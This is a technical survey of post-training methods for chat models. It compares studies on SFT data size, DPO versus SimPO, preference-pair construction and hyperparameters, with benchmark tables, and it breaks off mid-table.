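Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Zephyr*, the paper on a chat model that Hugging Face built from Mistral 7B. They trained the base model in four ways, using about 200,000 UltraChat conversations for SFT and pairs from 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts for DPO. They tested the models on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10, and on the first version of AlpacaEval, which compared answers with those of an older model, text-davinci-003, and did not correct for length.

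| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues found that DPO without SFT gave by far the worst model, and concluded that a model can't learn from preference feedback at all without SFT first. After SFT, DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36. Its AlpacaEval gain of 0.4 points was well within the standard error of about 1.2. More SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers lowered both scores, so DPO's gain on MT-Bench didn't come simply from seeing better answers.

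Their sample outputs suggest that the DPO-only model had failed to learn the chat template, rather than being unable to learn in general. Asked which position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place, it answered correctly. But without the template it didn't stop there, and kept printing the markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. A judge will mark down a correct answer followed by a page of stray markers.

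The DPO gradient probably explains this. Chosen and rejected answers both finish with the same end marker. SFT raises the marker's probability on every example, but DPO raises it after the chosen answer and lowers it after the rejected one, so the two DPO effects largely cancel.

The learning rate may also have mattered. Tunstall and colleagues used a peak rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO. The lower rate suits small corrections to an SFT model, but a base model has to change more. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared the two starting points for other preference losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They searched higher rates for the base model ($6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$) than for the SFT model ($5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$). Skipping SFT may therefore hurt performance less than the Zephyr result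 suggests.

The drawback also depends on the preference loss. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with three alternatives, using the same base model and datasets. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and CPO drops the reference model and adds the SFT loss on chosen answers. The study also tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

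| | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, starting from the SFT model | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
| MT-Bench, starting from the base model | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 | 6.06 |
| MMLU, starting from the SFT model | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 59.1% |
| MMLU, starting from the base model | 63.1% | 62.4% | 62.3% | 62.6% |

CPO loses little without an SFT stage, probably because its supervised term partly replaces that stage. KTO also loses little but has no such term, so this can't be the whole explanation. On MMLU, all four methods scored about three points higher without SFT. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and doesn't require a well-formed chat answer, so the two benchmarks together suggest that the models without SFT lacked skill in writing chat answers more than they lacked knowledge.

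Two other comparisons also support running SFT before DPO. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) reports that DPO alone often fails to beat a large SFT-trained model. ORPO, whose loss includes a supervised term, depended less on an SFT start. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compares training methods on a 350-million-parameter model, using a combined measure of helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model scored 32%, DPO alone 41%, SFT alone 52%, and SFT followed by DPO 55%. The test had only 100 prompts, too few to distinguish the last two scores. DPO also ran for only one epoch (one pass through the data) with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, while SFT ran for two full epochs.

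### The cold-start problem in mathematics

A base model can lack other abilities besides ending its answers. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) found that DPO on a base model made little progress in mathematics even with thousands of preference pairs, which the paper calls the cold-start problem. The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and required numbered steps followed by a final answer on its own line.

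They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples in total, using 10%, 1% or none of them for SFT. Using less than 10% of the examples for SFT was enough to raise performance on problems like these by 15–20%. KTO showed the same pattern as DPO. On instruction following, where a program checks requirements such as length or format, adding SFT data improved performance more gradually.

They read 50 test answers from each model and checked whether the final answer was correct, whether the text contained any multistep reasoning, and whether it followed the exact layout. The base model often gave only a final answer, even though the system message described the layout. DPO on the base model produced some multistep text, but it didn't teach the layout or meaningfully raise accuracy. When the model was first trained with SFT on 1,000 examples and then with DPO, it followed the layout and solved many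 more problems.

One of the problems involves two pairs of high heels that together cost $5 less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The four models answered as follows:

| Training | Answer to the boots problem | Average answer length, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | "$200", with no working | 289 |
| 1,000 SFT examples | Correct layout, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 | 426 |
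| 10,000 preference pairs | Repeats one meaningless line and never answers | 568 |
| 1,000 SFT examples, then 9,000 pairs | Correct layout and correct answer | 446 |

The training answers averaged 457 characters. DPO alone overshot this length with rambling text, while both models with SFT came close to it.

Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that DPO penalises the move to step-by-step answers because they are so unlike the base model's usual output. The optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective shows how this could happen. Suppose a base model writes a step-by-step answer once in a million attempts, and such answers receive a reward 1 higher than other answers. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies their odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises their probability to only 2%. If SFT first raises their probability to 1%, the same multiplication brings it to 99.6%.

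Lowering β weakens the penalty for leaving the base model, but it did not replace SFT when Raghavendra and colleagues tried it. With values below their usual 0.1, and with 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, maths scores improved only slightly. On this account, a lower β should have helped more, since in the example β = 0.05 would raise the probability from one in a million to 99.8% without any SFT. The penalty is probably only part of the problem.

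Another possible cause is the way they made their preference pairs. A Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 1,000 SFT maths answers wrote both answers in each pair, and GPT-4o scored them for layout and correctness. Many pairs probably contained two answers in roughly the right layout. Such pairs can teach a model to prefer correct steps, but they give it little signal for learning to write steps at all. Even the run with no SFT examples therefore used data from an SFT model, and a developer with only a base model would have to get the pairs from somewhere else.

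### Dividing a fixed number of examples

The maths test was part of a larger experiment with more than 1,000 training runs. Raghavendra and colleagues varied the total number of training examples from 100 to 20,000. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the total for SFT, and the rest were preference pairs. They trained and tested models separately on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained with LoRA for two epochs per stage.

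Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. This may be because an SFT example specifies every token of a good answer, while a preference pair provides a single comparison. With more data, recipes with a larger share of preference pairs did better, as long as some SFT remained. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, training on 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT matched training on 20,000 examples with 75% used for SFT.

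Adding preference pairs helped less in maths, where even the best split beat SFT alone by only a modest amount. Without an SFT stage, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gained little or nothing from DPO, while the 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved on summarisation and instruction following.

Counting examples treats an SFT answer and a preference label as equally expensive. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce the maths data, an SFT answer cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. For human work, they cite similar costs of $0.50 to $1.00 per SFT answer and $0.67 per preference label. They recalculated the results for cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 and found that SFT was the better use of money only with small budgets or when an SFT answer cost much less than a preference label.

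The threshold of 1,000 examples is a rough guide because each run covered a single task, no model had more than 8 billion parameters, and the main DPO experiments kept β and the learning rate fixed across splits. A mix of tasks would need enough SFT examples to show the expected answer format for each task.

### How much SFT a general chat model needs

For open-ended chat, the best evidence on how much SFT to run comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues. They first tested whether SFT works better as a separate stage. ORPO and ASFT were designed to train the base model in a single stage, on the SFT loss plus a preference term. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared this with running SFT first and then training on the preference term alone. They used Llama 3.1 8B and took both the SFT answers and the preference pairs from UltraFeedback, so the two-stage recipe had no extra data.

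| Recipe | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Base model, then ORPO with its SFT term | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| Base model, then ASFT with its SFT term | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then ASFT with its SFT term | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then ASFT without its SFT term | 16.4% | 10.6% |
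| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

The separate SFT stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.3 points for ORPO and 1.9 for ASFT, but only when the second stage had no SFT term. With the original losses, which include an SFT term, starting from the SFT model scored slightly lower than starting from the base model. The comparison didn't include training the base model on either preference term alone, so it doesn't show how much leaving out SFT altogether would lower the score.

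Next they varied the amount of SFT by training seven checkpoints on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, or 2,079 to 207,865 conversations. From each checkpoint, and from the base model, they ran eight preference methods on UltraFeedback. Performance levelled off at around 10% of the SFT data for all the methods. With 5–10%, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, the models reached at least 95% of their full-data score on AlpacaEval 2. A model with a full-data win rate of 28% would therefore lose at most 1.4 points.

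UltraFeedback has about 60,000 pairs, so these SFT sets made up roughly 15–25% of all training examples. That is close to the 25% share that worked well in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, though the tasks and training methods differed.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that with only 1–5% of the SFT data, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods, including SimPO and ORPO. They did not establish why, but DPO and IPO use a reference model, which may help when the starting model is still weak. Someone with only a few thousand SFT conversations has some reason to try DPO before SimPO.

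The 5–10% figure may not apply to other settings. The smaller SFT sets meant fewer training steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of example variety from the effect of the amount of training. AlpacaEval 2 also barely tests long conversations, tool use or mathematics, where a model might need more examples.

How many times to repeat the SFT data is a separate choice from how much data to collect. The best Zephyr model was trained for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, and it scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. When Tunstall and colleagues trained the SFT model for more than one epoch, longer DPO training lowered the score. Too much SFT can also harm later reinforcement learning.

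### A task on which DPO alone works

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that skipping SFT barely reduced performance. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 283,011 examples to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and tested it on another 40,430. In each preference pair, the correct label was the chosen answer and the incorrect label was the rejected one.

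| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 SFT epochs, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 SFT epochs, then DPO | 90.05% |

The late switch to DPO ranked first, but only 0.18 points ahead of SFT alone. Sampling error on a test set of this size is about 0.15 points for each score. Feng and Yang ran each recipe once and used the same test data to pick the best epoch, so the order of the top recipes could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

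The task explains why DPO alone did so well. With two possible labels, the probabilities sum to one, so raising the correct label's probability and lowering the incorrect label's are the same change. Let $z$ be the correct label's raw score minus the incorrect label's. The correct label then has probability $\sigma(z)$, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma(\beta z)$$

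The second formula is the preference loss as Feng and Yang state it, without a reference model. At β = 1 the two losses are identical. Feng and Yang used β = 0.2, which changes only the scale of the score, so their DPO-only run was in effect another form of supervised training. The model also had a dedicated output layer for the two labels, so it didn't have to learn a chat template or when to stop generating.

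None of this holds for open-ended answers. When training lowers the probability of one bad answer, that probability can move to countless other bad answers, as in the earlier three-answer example. Feng and Yang's second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, was open-ended, but it had only 131 training poems. Adding DPO after SFT improved a measure of character overlap with the original by 0.19 to 0.28 points in the two better set-ups, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. The experiment used too little data to settle the question for small models.

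### Stage order in open recipes

Several prominent open recipes from 2025 run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) took this order from the Tülu 3 recipe and reported that every stage transferred easily to new models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the order for two of its model families, Think, which writes out its reasoning, and Instruct, which answers directly. The Allen Institute for AI developed both families and published the data and checkpoints for each stage.

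These recipes use far more SFT data than the experiments above suggest is needed. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, then trains on about 2.2 million more SFT examples before DPO on about 260,000 pairs. Those additional SFT examples are more than 100 times the number at which AlpacaEval 2 scores levelled off for Gorbatovski and colleagues.

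The difference makes sense if SFT teaches both the form of a chat answer and specific skills. A model can learn the form from a few thousand examples, but function calling, long reasoning and precise instruction following each need their own data. While choosing their SFT mix, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. Adding instruction-following data raised the score on IFEval, a test of precise instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered one coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. A single chat benchmark would not have shown the loss or the size of the gain.

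They also found that further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made their Think SFT model worse. But DPO improved the model on a wide range of benchmarks when they used the same kind of answers as the chosen half of preference pairs and answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half. The idea, which they call delta learning, is that the difference between two answers can be useful even when imitating the better one is not.

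DPO can also bring unwanted changes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO stage more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users sycophantically, and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. Comparing the model with its SFT checkpoint made it possible to trace the change to DPO.

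The Olmo 3 release also includes RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They show that developers can skip both SFT and DPO in that setting, but not that offline DPO works from a base model, because reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model samples itself. "Base" has also become a looser term since Zephyr. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of pretraining. A base model trained this way has already seen examples like those in an SFT stage, and may need fewer of them afterwards than Mistral 7B did in 2023.

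### Sizing the SFT stage

The numbers in this procedure come mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They are starting values for a search, and a different model or task may need other amounts.

1. Sample about 50 answers from the starting model, using the chat template and system message planned for the final one. Count how many stop properly, how many follow the required form and how many are correct. A released chat model will often pass the first two checks, in which case it needs more SFT only for missing skills.

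2. Count the available examples. If there are fewer than about 1,000 in total, use all of them for SFT. With more, start with an SFT share of 10–25%. For a general chat model, 10,000 to 20,000 varied conversations are a reasonable first target. Use different prompts in the two stages, because Raghavendra and colleagues got worse results in early experiments when they reused them.

3. Train several SFT checkpoints on growing subsets of the data, such as 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 examples, for one epoch each. Repeat the checks from step 1 on every checkpoint. With LoRA, this search is cheap compared with human labelling. Raghavendra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 maths examples in about an hour, on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour.

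4. Run the same short preference stage from each checkpoint, trying two or three learning rates. Include the starting model without SFT as a control, with some higher learning rates. Compare the scores after preference training, because extra SFT epochs can cause longer DPO training to lower the score, as Tunstall and colleagues found with Zephyr. Keep the SFT-only models in the comparison too, because a preference stage may add little on tasks with one correct answer.

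5. Repeat the leading recipes with another random seed, then pick the smallest SFT set whose final score is within the noise of the best.

6. Test each required skill separately and add SFT data where one is missing, then rerun the other tests to catch losses. If more good examples no longer improve the model, try them as chosen answers in preference pairs, with clearly weaker answers as the rejected ones.

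## Setting up the DPO or SimPO stage

After SFT, the remaining steps are to choose the preference pairs, choose the training settings and check the model as it trains. In the experiments below, changing either the pairs or the learning rate could move a chat score by ten points or more, so it makes sense to settle those before making small adjustments to β and γ.

### Building the pairs

The quickest way to start is with an existing dataset. UltraFeedback, which supplied the pairs in many of the experiments so far, contains answers from a range of models, scored by GPT-4. The alternative is on-policy data, where the SFT model generates the answers and a reward model ranks them.

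Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback's own answers for their Base models. For their Instruct models they kept only its prompts and made new pairs in three steps:

1. Sample five answers to each prompt from the starting model at temperature 0.8. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and values below 1 favour the likelier tokens.
2. Score the five answers with PairRM, a small reward model.
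3. Keep the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

They did this once, before training. The answers therefore match the starting model, and become less typical of the policy as it changes.

How well the responses are ranked affects the trained model's performance. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7.9 points with DPO and 9.0 with SimPO. They also changed β and γ for SimPO, so the new labels may not account for all of its gain.

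Other teams vary the numbers and add filters. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) samples four answers per prompt at temperature 1.0 and uses gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the judge. For safety prompts, the best answer had to score above 3 and beat the worst by at least one point. The team also dropped pairs if one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies the idea to a research agent, comparing whole sequences of steps instead of single answers. It pairs each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst, which gives up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total after removing ties.

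A length filter is useful because DPO can learn any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, whether or not it has to do with quality. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

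Suppose 60% of the chosen answers are long, 40% of the rejected ones are long, and the two sets differ in no other way. If the SFT model writes long answers half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes them 99.97% of the time. A real run moves in that direction but stops well short of the optimum.

### When the model's own answers are better

On-policy pairs take more work to produce, since each prompt needs several answers generated and scored, and they don't always give a better model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared them with pairs built from UltraFeedback's answers. PairRM labelled both sets, so only the source of the answers differed. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the starting model's answer to an UltraFeedback answer.

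| Starting model | Before DPO | After DPO on UltraFeedback answers | After DPO on its own answers | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B, after a DPO round on UltraFeedback answers | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Zephyr-7B, after a DPO round on its own answers | 13.7% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 58% |
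| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |

Zephyr did best when it trained on existing preference pairs first and then on its own answers. Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own answers, probably because even the best of them were poor.

The last column can also be used as a test before training, and it takes little compute. For each prompt, the reward model compares each of two answers from the model with each of two from the dataset, giving four comparisons. If the model's answers win more than half, Sun and colleagues advise using on-policy pairs. (One of their table captions defines the score the other way round, but only this reading fits their algorithm and results.) The rule failed once in the table, for the Zephyr model that had already trained on its own answers. A few hundred prompts are enough to tell 40% from 62%.

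Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to the diversity and quality of the answers in the training pairs. They made another set of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose answers were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Training the Zephyr SFT model on these pairs raised its score by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the new pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data. A weak model seems to need varied examples first and higher-quality ones later, although the full comparison of diversity and quality covers only Zephyr.

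Another option is to mix the two sources. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% did no better. When the chosen answers were of low quality, the same change added only about two points.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Both approaches so far aim for the best available chosen answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is necessary. Their hypothesis, which is behind the Olmo 3 pairs described earlier, is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair (the delta), even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes.

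Geng and colleagues showed the mechanism in a small experiment. They measured "quality" by the number of bold section headings and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers with two or three headings. Before this training, the model already wrote about six.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
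| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT made the model's outputs more like the example. DPO trained the model to favor more headings, because the pairs ranked three headings above two and didn't show that more than three would be too many. After DPO, the model put almost every word in bold. So DPO can take a model beyond its data, but it can also take a harmless preference much too far.

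Geng and colleagues' main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and used general answers to about 265,000 prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct generated every chosen answer, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct generated every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of having a judge score the answers. A later check with GPT-4o matched this assumption in 80.5% of pairs.

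Before DPO, the SFT model averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks, and the 3B model that wrote the chosen answers averaged 57.5. DPO raised the SFT model's average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o scoring, gave 63.0. The 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues picked their best run from several settings and five random seeds, but their much cheaper data worked about as well. The method also worked with SimPO, though the gain was slightly smaller.

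To see how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers should be, they paired Qwen models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations. Average scores rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two combinations left the model worse than before DPO. Both used the 72B model's answers as the chosen ones, with the rejected answers coming from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. In these cases, the chosen and rejected answers were both much better than the SFT model's own, and training lowered the probability of both.

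Training on the gap between a larger and a smaller model can also make a model worse at some things. With the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, average resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one. The Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause. Anyone who labels pairs by model size should check that the larger model is better at everything that matters.

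### Better chosen answers or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues trained the same Tülu SFT model but put more emphasis on the quality of the chosen answer. They graded five UltraFeedback answers per prompt with a reward model, then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer. When they always chose the best answer, the quality of the rejected answer hardly mattered, and AlpacaEval 2 scores stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When they always rejected the worst answer, better chosen answers raised the score from 25.8% to 36.5%. Widening the gap between the two answers while keeping the chosen answers identical added at most 1.4 points.

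The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Training on even Pan and colleagues' weakest chosen answers roughly doubled the SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score of 12.7%, as delta learning would predict. Their gaps may also have been past the point where Geng and colleagues saw the benefit level off, though the two teams used different scales. In Pan and colleagues' results, better chosen answers helped mainly on AlpacaEval 2, with a gain of 10.7 points compared with about one point on GSM8K and IFEval. Geng and colleagues instead averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code.

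For a chat assistant, then, money is better spent on good chosen answers than on making the rejected ones worse. Pairing a weak chosen answer with an even weaker rejected one makes sense when better answers are too expensive or don't exist.

Pan and colleagues prove that when DPO pairs fixed, high-quality chosen answers with fresh samples from the current policy, its gradient for small β is close to the SFT gradient on the chosen answers, plus a pull toward the reference model. In their test, the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Anyone planning this set-up should try plain SFT first.

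### Learning rate and epochs

Meng and colleagues tried batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three epochs, and found that 128 pairs and a single epoch generally worked best for every method. They searched learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ separately for each method, warming up over the first 10% of steps and then gradually lowering the rate. Geng and colleagues also used one epoch but searched lower rates for the main DPO runs, from $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The lower rates are not surprising, because batches of 32 pairs give four times as many updates per epoch as batches of 128.

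The learning rate decides how much other ability the model loses in exchange for better chat answers. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three rates:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
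| $10^{-6}$ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The highest learning rate gave the best chat score, and Meng and colleagues released that model. They noticed the damage to mathematics and knowledge only after users reported it. For most purposes, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ would have been the better choice. Gemma-2-9B-it did not have this trade-off, and all three of its scores changed by less than 1.5 points between $6 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. Because the safe range depends on the starting model, a learning-rate search needs at least one test of something other than chat.

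### Choosing β and γ

For DPO, Meng and colleagues searched β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. For SimPO, they recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. The two losses apply β to quantities of different size, so a value chosen for one would not suit the other. With β = 2, the example pair from earlier would have a DPO margin of 12 instead of 0.6, and such pairs would add almost nothing to the gradient after a very small change in the policy.

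The scale of β can also differ between versions of DPO. Geng and colleagues used a version that divides each log-probability change by the answer's length, and they tried β values of 5 and 10. For a 300-token answer, β = 5 in that version gives the same implicit reward as β = 0.017 in standard DPO. A β value from a paper or configuration file is therefore useful only with the exact loss it was used with.

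Meng and colleagues' final SimPO settings show how far the best values can stray from their own advice:

| Starting model | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, PairRM labels | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | $10^{-6}$ |
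| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | $10^{-6}$ |

The ratio γ/β in the last row is in the middle of the range, even though the row looks extreme. This ratio is the gap in average log-probability per token at which a pair's loss falls to 0.69. At a ratio of 0.3, the loss reaches that value when the chosen answer's typical token probability is about 1.35 times the rejected one's. Searching over β and the ratio is easier than searching over β and γ, because changing β while holding γ fixed also changes this gap.

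A smaller β in DPO lets the model move further from the reference model. This improved Mistral-Base's results on AlpacaEval 2, and Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model has little value. SimPO's β also affected how far the model moved from the reference model, but less strongly than DPO's at high values.

DPO doesn't need a γ. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) added one in *RainbowPO* and found that performance fell steadily as it grew. They explain why SimPO differs by treating its γ as a substitute for the reference model. DPO already subtracts the reference model's preference between the two answers, which varies by pair, while SimPO subtracts the same γ from every pair. In their tests, a weighted mixture of these two terms worked better than either alone, but it adds another setting to tune.

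Length normalisation in DPO is worth trying if chosen and rejected answers differ systematically in length. Meng and colleagues found that it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.9 points for Mistral-Base, whose preference pairs had a strong length bias, but lowered it by 5.1 points for Mistral-Instruct, whose pairs did not.

### The cost of the reference model

At each step, DPO runs both answers through the policy and the frozen reference model, while SimPO runs them only through the policy. In Meng and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-Base on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO used about 20% less run time and 10% less peak memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation. The time saving is about what one would expect, because a backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass. The reference model's forward pass is therefore about a quarter of DPO's compute,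 or a fifth if the software repeats the policy's forward pass to save memory.

Much of this overhead is avoidable. The reference model and the pairs stay fixed during offline training, so the reference log-probabilities do too. A script can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and remove the reference model from memory before training begins. For 60,000 pairs, the file takes up less than a megabyte. Meng and colleagues note that this would make DPO as memory-efficient as SimPO, though it wasn't standard practice when they wrote.

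For a single epoch, precomputing the reference log-probabilities saves memory but not much time, since the reference model still has to process every answer once. It saves more time when the stored values are reused across epochs or across runs in a search over learning rates and β. They can be reused as long as the SFT checkpoint, chat template and maximum length stay the same.

The hyperparameter search usually takes more compute than the final training run. Geng and colleagues needed four to six hours on one H100 server to train an 8B model with DPO on 100,000 pairs. At that speed, trying four learning rates with two values of β would take 32 to 48 hours. On-policy data requires further compute to generate and score answers. Sampling five answers for each of 60,000 prompts, for example, produces 300,000 answers to score.

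### What to watch during training

The first logged loss in a DPO run should be 0.69, the value before DPO has updated the policy. Any other value suggests that the policy and reference model received different text, perhaps because of a changed template or truncated answers, or that dropout was on. SimPO has no fixed starting loss.

After that, the margin and reward accuracy should rise on pairs kept out of training. If they rise only on the training pairs, the model is memorising. If neither changes, the learning rate may be too low or the labels too noisy. Good values on held-out pairs don't guarantee the best win rate. In Meng and colleagues' experiment with larger margins, described earlier, the model with the highest reward accuracy had a larger γ than the model with the highest win rate. It helps to save several checkpoints and compare their answers with the SFT model's on a few hundred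 prompts, using a different judge from the one that labelled the pairs.

The average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers should be logged separately, because both can fall while the margin between them grows. A later section covers this problem.

A rough estimate of KL divergence takes a few hundred fresh answers from the policy. It is worth measuring for SimPO too, because SimPO's loss has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. No particular value marks the point where KL divergence becomes harmful. In Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base runs, the smaller β gave both the higher KL divergence and the better win rate. A sudden jump between checkpoints is more informative than the value at any one checkpoint.

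Answer length can be a misleading sign of quality. Removing length normalisation from SimPO lowered the win rates of both Mistral models in the earlier ablation, but Mistral-Base's AlpacaEval 2 answers became repetitive and about 25% longer, while Mistral-Instruct's became about 6% shorter.

So somebody has to read the samples. Fifty answers from each checkpoint, to the same prompts each time, will show repeated phrases, missing endings or excessive bold type long before a benchmark explains them. Geng and colleagues' heading experiment shows why a metric isn't enough, since the model that put nearly every word in bold scored very well on the experiment's own measure.

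## How the recipes compare on win rate and reward

On AlpacaEval 2, a preference stage often raises an SFT model's win rate by ten points or more. The choice between DPO and SimPO usually matters less, and studies disagree about which is better. SimPO led in all four main settings of the 2024 paper that introduced it. Later studies that tuned both methods found anything from a near tie to a clear lead for DPO.

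### SimPO's 2024 results

Meng and colleagues trained both methods from the same starting models. The table gives their win rates for Llama-3 in per cent. The Instruct model appears twice because they first labelled its preference pairs with PairRM and later with the stronger ArmoRM.

| Setting | Measure | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
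| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.6 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
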